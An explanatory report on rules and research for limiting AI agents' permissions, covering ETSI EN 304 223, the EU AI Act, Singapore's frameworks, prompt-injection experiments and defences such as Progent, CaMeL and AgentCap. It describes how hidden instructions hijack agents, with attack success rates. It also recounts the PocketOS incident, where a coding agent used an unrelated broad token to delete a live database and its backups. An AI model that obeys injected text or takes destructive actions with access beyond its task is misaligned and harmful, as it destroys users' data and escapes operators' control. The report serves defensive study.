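
ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as European Standards Organisations (ETSI, 2026). One of its committees can approve a technical specification, but a European Standard also needs the approval of national standards organisations. SecurityWorldMarket reports in *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* that these organisations voted for the AI security standard. The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025.

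National organisations then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards, according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

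Adoption by a national standards body doesn't make a standard compulsory or harmonised. Companies can follow a harmonised standard to show that they comply with a particular EU law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

### What the standard requires

EN 304 223 applies to developers, who create or adapt AI systems, and to system operators, who deploy or maintain them. It also covers data custodians, who control the data and the permissions to use it. A company can have several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent and runs it on its own computers is both a developer and a system operator. ETSI did not design the standard for academics who test systems only for research.

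The standard doesn't name agents. ETSI defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions. The list doesn't include actions, but an agent still seems to fit the definition because a tool call is an output that other software carries out.

Several provisions affect what an agent can access and how people oversee it:

| Provision | Who is responsible | What they do | Strength |
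|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | Developers and operators | Limit and risk-assess the AI system's permissions on other systems | Shall |
| 5.2.1-1 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Keep an inventory of assets and the connections between them | Shall |
| 5.2.2-1 | Developers and operators | Evaluate their access controls and choose measures to secure models, data and APIs | Shall |
| 5.2.2-3 | Developers | Separate development environments and apply least privilege there | Shall |
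| 5.4.2-1 | Operators | Log system and user actions | Shall |
| 5.1.4-1 | Developers and operators | Build in ways for people to oversee the system | Should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Repeat security tests after a major update | Should |

Provision 5.1.2-6 is the main rule on permissions. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its developers and operators must ensure that its permissions on them are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". Provision 2.6 of the British code is identical.

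Provision 5.1.2-6 is close to least privilege but less strict, because it limits a working system's permissions to what it needs for everything it is supposed to do, rather than for its current task. The standard uses the term "least privilege" only for the environments in which developers build and tune models.

Suppose a theatre runs an agent that answers questions, sells seats and gives refunds. It needs permission to read the seating plan, create bookings and issue refunds. If the agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and 30 of them involve a refund, it doesn't need the refund permission in the other 970. ETSI's rule lets the agent keep that permission all day, because one of its functions requires it. Under the six-agency guidance, the theatre would revoke it after each refund. EN 304 223 also sets no maximum lifetime for access tokens and doesn't require an agent to have its own account.

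The duty to assess risks could partly make up for this. Before granting permission to issue refunds, the theatre would have to consider what might happen if a customer's message contained hidden instructions. It might then limit each refund to the price of the ticket, or require staff to approve refunds above $200.

ETSI does discuss agents in its guide, a technical report from May 2025. It connects the permissions rule with "agentic systems", whose actions are not fully predictable and which attackers can manipulate. Under this rule, ETSI recommends least-privilege access to the data and systems that an AI system uses, which goes further than the standard's wording. It also recommends that risk assessments cover every state the model could be in, including those the developer doesn't expect.

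One of the guide's examples is a chatbot connected to a booking system. ETSI suggests examining what would happen if the chatbot used its connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. The theatre's agent might issue a refund before checking that the customer had bought a ticket. ETSI also suggests giving a security specialist a list of the chatbot's connections and permissions and asking what harm the chatbot could do with them. This may take the least effort of any check in the documents on agents, since it needs only the list and an hour or two of the specialist's time.

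The guide also covers platforms that let customers add plugins, such as a calendar or an email service. ETSI recommends testing how these features interact, which could reveal permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. However, the guide contains examples rather than requirements, and ETSI wrote it for the earlier technical specification.

### Checking the permissions rule

Any developer or operator could agree to be assessed against EN 304 223. ETSI refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for the assessment method. That specification was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK.

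An assessor could check provision 5.1.2-6 by listing the agent's permissions on other systems, then asking which function needs each one and whether the operator assessed its risks. The theatre's agent might still be able to delete customer accounts because a developer needed that permission during testing. That permission would fail because no function needs it. The refund permission would also fail if nobody had assessed its risks, even though the agent needs it. The assessor could then send requests that are not on the approved list to the booking system and confirm that it refuses them.

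A missing risk assessment is easier to prove than an unnecessary permission, since an operator can often argue that a function might need the permission one day. But an assessment doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators consider cost and their tolerance for risk when they choose controls, so the theatre could record the danger of unlimited refunds and accept it.

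ETSI sets no penalty for breaking the standard. Pressure to comply is more likely to come from customers, because an organisation that follows the standard must investigate its outside providers and should ensure that they follow it too. In the guide, ETSI suggests asking cloud and model providers for evidence. A large buyer could write the standard into its contracts, as the Pentagon did with NIST's requirements. A supplier whose agent had excess permissions might then be in breach of contract.

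ETSI's next planned report in this series will apply the standard to generative AI. The topics ETSI announced in January 2026 include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, but not agents.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the ETSI standard, the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is legally binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, as well as some safety components of products such as machinery. Article 15 applies to an agent only if the agent is a high-risk system or part of one.

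Article 15 requires these systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The protections must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality.

That sentence is the closest the article comes to a rule on permissions. Suppose a recruitment agent ranks job applications and can also change payroll records, though it never needs to. The extra permission doesn't by itself breach Article 15. But if an applicant could use hidden text in a CV to make the agent raise someone's salary, the agent's provider (the company that developed it or had it developed) would find it hard to argue that the system was resilient. Removing the permission would prevent the payroll change, though the hidden text might still improve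 the applicant's ranking.

The sentence also concerns attacks by outsiders, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that finds a forgotten password and uses it to finish a task. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA address that kind of behaviour. A regulator might instead apply another part of Article 15, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems.

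Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws regulate.

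Companies could use the extra time to prepare, but they probably still have no harmonised standard to follow. If the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that systems following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, the other two recognised standards organisations, to write the Act's harmonised standards. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, was still waiting for them when it wrote a guide to conformity assessment, before the EU approved the Omnibus. A provider could cite EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but following it doesn't create the legal presumption.

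For most uses the Act lists, including recruitment, providers will check their own systems before putting them on the market. National authorities can then examine the documents and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two.

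ETSI notes in EN 304 223 that operators can also be providers under the Act if they change an AI system. An employer that buys a recruitment agent and connects it to payroll might therefore take on the provider's duties, depending on how substantial the change was.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has two documents on agents, each from a different government agency. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched in Davos on 22 January 2026, more than three months before the six-agency guidance came out. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework applies to every organisation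 that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them, but compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts. The first, "assessing and bounding the risks upfront", comes closest to covering permissions, since limiting an agent's tools and data is a way to bound its risks before it starts work. Human approval belongs mainly in the second, "making humans meaningfully accountable". Giving each agent its own account would be one of the "technical controls and processes" in the third, as the framework has no separate part on identity. The fourth covers end users' responsibility.

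These headings are too general to serve as a test. An assessor could compare a company's written limits on an agent with the agent's actual permissions, but this would show only whether the company had kept to its own limits. ETSI's wording gives an assessor slightly more to check, because each permission needs both a function and a risk assessment.

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May after receiving comments from more than 60 companies. It added case studies involving Google, Tencent and others (MLex, *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*, 2026). It also added material on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). NIST objected to the number of approval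 requests, but automation bias can weaken human approval even when requests are rare.

### Singapore's security guidance

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published the other document, an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, on 17 June 2026. The addendum's measures are voluntary. The public consultation ended on 31 December 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's addendum on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the text as final, although a line on the agency's web page still labels it "for public consultation".

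The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is an addendum for system owners. It explains how to assess risks based on what an agent can do, then sets out controls for each stage of development and use. One method it recommends is "mapping out agentic workflows" to find the points that an attacker could exploit. Its examples cover systems with different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, fraud detection and automated registration of new clients.

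A bank could use the method on an agent that registers clients by reading the application, checking the identity document, searching a sanctions list and opening the account. An applicant controls the text in the application and may be able to forge the document, so hidden instructions could enter at either of the first two steps. The agent uses its most harmful permission, to open an account, at the last step. The bank can therefore see from the map that a human check belongs between the sanctions search and the opening of the account. The bank could also let the agent only prepare the account and have a member of staff open it.

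This is easier to check than a general promise to limit risks. An assessor could compare the map with the tools connected to the agent, and any tool missing from the map would need an explanation. The assessor could then use the agent's credential to try to open an account without approval.

Both of Singapore's documents are voluntary, and departing from them carries no penalty in itself. But organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law points out. If the bank's agent opened accounts for people on the sanctions list, the bank would be accountable under existing law and could not use the guidance's voluntary status as a defence.

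In a discussion paper also called *Securing Agentic AI*, CSA and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describe conventional security controls as "necessary but not sufficient" for agents. Attackers can exploit an agent's autonomy as well as flaws in the software around it.

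## Evidence on whether limiting permissions works

In published experiments, software that enforces permissions outside the model stops most prompt injection attacks, but the agent usually completes fewer tasks. It doesn't reliably stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the task requires. Most of this evidence comes from simulated email, bank and travel accounts, and from researchers testing their own systems. NIST's January 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists least privilege among the measures that some organisations have begun to apply to agents.

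### How easily attackers hijack agents

The US AI Safety Institute, as NIST's AI centre was then called, published its tests of agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* on 17 January 2025. The staff used AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each trial, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text in which an attacker instructs it to do a different one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

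The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of trials. The staff and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 percent of trials, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The 11 percent figure therefore measured only the model's resistance to attacks its developer could have known about.

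Attacks also succeeded more often when repeated. NIST's staff chose five tasks for an attacker to attempt, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent on a single try and 80 percent when they tried each attack 25 times.

That model is now two years old, and later results vary widely. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models and hijacked every model at least once, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports that the success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) measured an attack success rate of 33.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of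 Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with real-world tools and carefully written attacks. They misused their privileges in an average of 79 or 91 percent of cases, depending on how the agent planned its work. But two 2026 models resisted all 20 attacks in a small banking test reported in *aiAuthZ* (2026).

These tests used different attacks and tools, so their figures don't form a trend. They do show that an operator can't assume a model will refuse every injected instruction, even if it refuses most.

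### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and may restrict its inputs, for example by allowing Slack messages only to one person. The software blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read any outside text. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. If P is the current set of rules and P′ the proposed one, a solver (a program that settles logical questions by fixed methods) checks whether

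A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A is the set of tool calls that the rules allow. If the condition holds, the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, and Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. A hidden instruction might persuade the model to propose a rule for sending email to a stranger, but the solver would recognise this as an expansion.

With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On Agent Security Bench, a second test with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent.

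Progent's developers also report that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. Suresh and Gao, who were testing Progent as a competitor to their own system, got a less favourable result. Their agent completed about 81 percent of ordinary tasks without protection and 68 percent under Progent, whose rules often blocked legitimate calls with unexpected inputs. Suresh and Gao also restored two travel attacks that Progent's developers had left out as unrealistic.

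CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model extracts values such as a date or an address from outside text, but can't give the first model instructions. Other software runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against a policy.

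*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports an independent rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running the MiMo-v2.5 model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. *SPA* (2026) found a similar drop in completed tasks in another system that plans before it reads. Without rules on the flow of data, the agent completed 53 percent of tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. With the rules, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 percent of tasks, mostly because the rules forbade it to use one tool's output as another's input.

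The permission systems with the best results in 2026 caused agents to fail fewer tasks. In AgentCap, the agent must state a purpose for each tool call, and separate software then issues a token for that call. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient's name must come from the user's request or another trusted source, so a name found only in a suspicious document doesn't qualify. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the software checks where the recipient's name came from as well as whether the agent may make payments.

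Muruaga, an independent researcher, tested the idea that some permissions are dangerous only in combination. His software records what the agent has done and blocks certain pairs of actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending a message outside the company. He also inserted the attacker's tool call himself after the agent's first legitimate call, so that the test didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack.

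| System | Tested by | Attack success without and with it | Users' tasks completed under attack, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | Its developers | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentCap's developers | 45.6% and more than 5.1% | 73.6% and 59.6% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | Its developers | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | Its developers | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% |
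| Bounded Agents, Claude models | Its developer | 75–100% and 0% (data theft only) | About 84% and 70–76% |

AgentCap appears to reduce task completion very little in these attack tests, because blocking an attack lets the agent return to the user's task. The reduction is clearer without attacks. On ordinary AgentDojo tasks, completion fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, it fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. Each AgentCap figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be chance.

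Attackers who know about a defence may also succeed more often. Progent's developers tried three attacks designed against it, including hidden text that told the model to allow every tool, and these succeeded only slightly more often. Muruaga's software blocked 23 of the 24 adaptive attacks he designed. The other attack split the theft across two sessions, which the software doesn't connect. Neither test was as demanding as letting hundreds of outsiders try, as Gray Swan did with models.

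Written instructions appear to be much weaker than enforced rules. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5, given only instructions, allowed 53 of 59 attempts to bypass its limits. In a separate experiment, enforcement outside the model reduced attack success from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. The experiments weren't matched, so they give only a rough comparison, but the results support the agencies' preference for limits that hold whether or not the model follows its instructions.

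### What a limit can't prevent

Least privilege limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, but an attacker can still misuse any permission the task requires. In Muruaga's InjecAgent test, forbidding combinations stopped all 544 data thefts, because each required the agent to read something and then send it. Of the attacks that did harm with a single action, 60.4 percent still succeeded, because the agent was allowed to take that action. In his AgentDojo test, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and 12 of those created calendar events during tasks that also required writing. The stranger who wanted the office manager's correspondence in a meeting description would also have relied on the agent's permission to create calendar events.

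Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude such attacks from Progent's aims. Their example is a seller who persuades a shopping agent to choose the seller's product from several valid options. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a more damaging example, in which an agent that is allowed to send email leaks data in a plausible-looking message.

More precise permissions reduce the problem. Permission to "pay this plumber for this repair" leaves an attacker much less to misuse than permission to "make payments". But some requests can't be made precise without defeating their purpose. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If the file contains an attacker's payment instruction, following it is arguably what the user asked for. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems ran into the same few cases, and treats them as a limit on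 what data tracking can achieve.

To see how much a payment limit can do, suppose a property manager's agent pays repair bills from an account that holds $60,000. It makes 200 payments a month, and its legitimate payments never total more than $2,000 a day. Each month, 12 payments exceed $500 and another 15 go to contractors the company has never paid before. A person handles any payment the rules block.

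| Rules, added one at a time | Most an outsider could take in a day | Most a known contractor could take in a day | Payments a month that need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0 |
| At most $500 per payment | $60,000 | $60,000 | 12 |
| At most $2,000 per day | $2,000 | $2,000 | 12 |
| Known contractors only | $0 | $2,000 | 27 |

The limit on each payment achieves nothing by itself, because a hijacked agent can make 120 payments of $500. The daily limit reduces the possible loss by 97 percent and adds no work. Restricting payments to known contractors stops outsiders but more than doubles the payments staff must handle. A dishonest contractor on the list could still take $2,000 a day, or $10,000 if nobody noticed for five working days.

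*aiAuthZ* tested a list like this on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 percent. The list brought no measurable benefit in that test because both models had already resisted the attacks. An operator might still want it as protection against better attacks.

A resistant model and spending caps also work well together. If attackers send the property manager's agent 200 malicious invoices in a year and 0.5 percent work, the company should expect one successful attack. That attack could cost $60,000 without the caps and $2,000 a day with them.

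### Who writes the rules

These results depend on good rules. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules by hand from descriptions of the tools and the benchmark's tasks, then left them unchanged throughout the tests, which kept them from adjusting the rules to particular attacks. But a real company doesn't have a complete list of the tasks its staff will give an agent.

Omitting a single rule can make a policy much less effective. When Muruaga deleted one forbidden pair of actions from his list, data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0 to 39.9 percent. His rules for the simulated office had to cover 32 tools, which he sorted into 8 kinds of action, and they included 7 forbidden pairs and 8 longer forbidden sequences. Rules can also be too strict without anyone noticing. AgentCap's checking software showed that two rules in one policy contradicted each other, so no agent could ever delete a customer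 record.

Having a model write the rules saves labour but makes them less reliable. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), no attack succeeded when the agent had ideal rules for each task. When a model selected the rules, attackers who knew about the defence succeeded in about 10 percent of banking scenarios, but never in the other three settings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a related risk in Progent, where hostile text could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver would detect this change, but someone would still have to reject it.

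Predicting which permissions a task will need is even harder. Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who tells an agent to do everything in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens the email, nobody can know that it will need to read the inbox and post a summary on Slack. The agent therefore learns of a legitimate need for new permissions the same way it would receive an attacker's request for them, by reading text during the task.

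CaMeL has to predict even more, because its planning model writes the program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that developers therefore have to document the format of every tool's output in advance, and describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a fixed set of tools, but less so for an agent that finds new ones as it works.

The wording of a policy can matter as much as the software that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies under the same enforcement system. Agents completed 62.5 percent of tasks under one and 33.2 percent under the other. An operator whose agent often fails may conclude that least privilege is impractical, when a better policy could let the agent complete many more tasks.

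*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that its system at first refused 20.4 percent of legitimate actions, and that reviewing mistakes case by case reduced this to 11.1 percent. That is still one legitimate action in nine, and people in a busy office would be strongly tempted to switch such a system off.

### What people approve

Most of these designs send difficult decisions to a person. Progent reduced attack success to zero when a human reviewed its rules, but its developers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would refuse any malicious address. Muruaga's better figure for completed tasks also relies on simulated approval, and studies of real users have found less encouraging results.

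In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Before the day began, participants in one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

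| Who decided | Participants | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which sent some actions to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Even the people who checked every action let through about 40 percent of the actions they hadn't requested. People who wrote their own rules did worse. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

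The result complicates NIST's warning that too many requests make people careless, because people who wrote their own rules received fewer requests than those who checked every action. People who chose "never" for an action saw no requests for it, so those who did see requests were probably more permissive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent read private messages for 19 of all 35 people who wrote rules (54 percent), compared with 35 percent of those who checked each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

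The study has limits. Yan assigned some later participants to the group with its own rules instead of at random, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group that checked everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have done so because they found it helpful.

Software professionals don't appear to be much more careful. Only 47.7 percent of those surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) believe they read permission requests carefully. The study also cites a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most requests from a coding agent may deserve approval. It would be more useful to measure how often people approve harmful requests.

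*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Fewer requests would have helped the first group of users, but the second needed to know which files would change.

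### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database involved no attacker, and no one had a chance to approve it. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which was reposted under the name lifeof_jer. He writes that Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, which hosted them.

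The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It then found an access token in an unrelated file, according to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), an article from Secure.com. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it allowed any operation. Secure.com sells security products and has an interest in such stories, though the AI Incident Database also describes the token as broadly scoped.

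The agent clearly had more permission than it needed. Its task required no access to the live database, and the token needed to allow only two operations. If Railway had issued a token limited to those two, the request to delete would have failed. Crane told IT Brew that the agent had blanket permission to delete, which is true of the token, but the token doesn't seem to have been meant for this task.

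Other safeguards were missing. Railway's system didn't prompt for confirmation or check whether the request came from the staging environment, according to the AI Incident Database. It also kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both and left a three-month-old snapshot. Railway later helped recover the data.

Crane published what he calls the agent's written confession, which lists the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event isn't reliable evidence of why it acted. But if those rules were in its instructions, they didn't prevent the request. Crane could not have intervened in nine seconds, so requiring a person's approval would have helped only if Railway or Cursor had held the request until someone answered.
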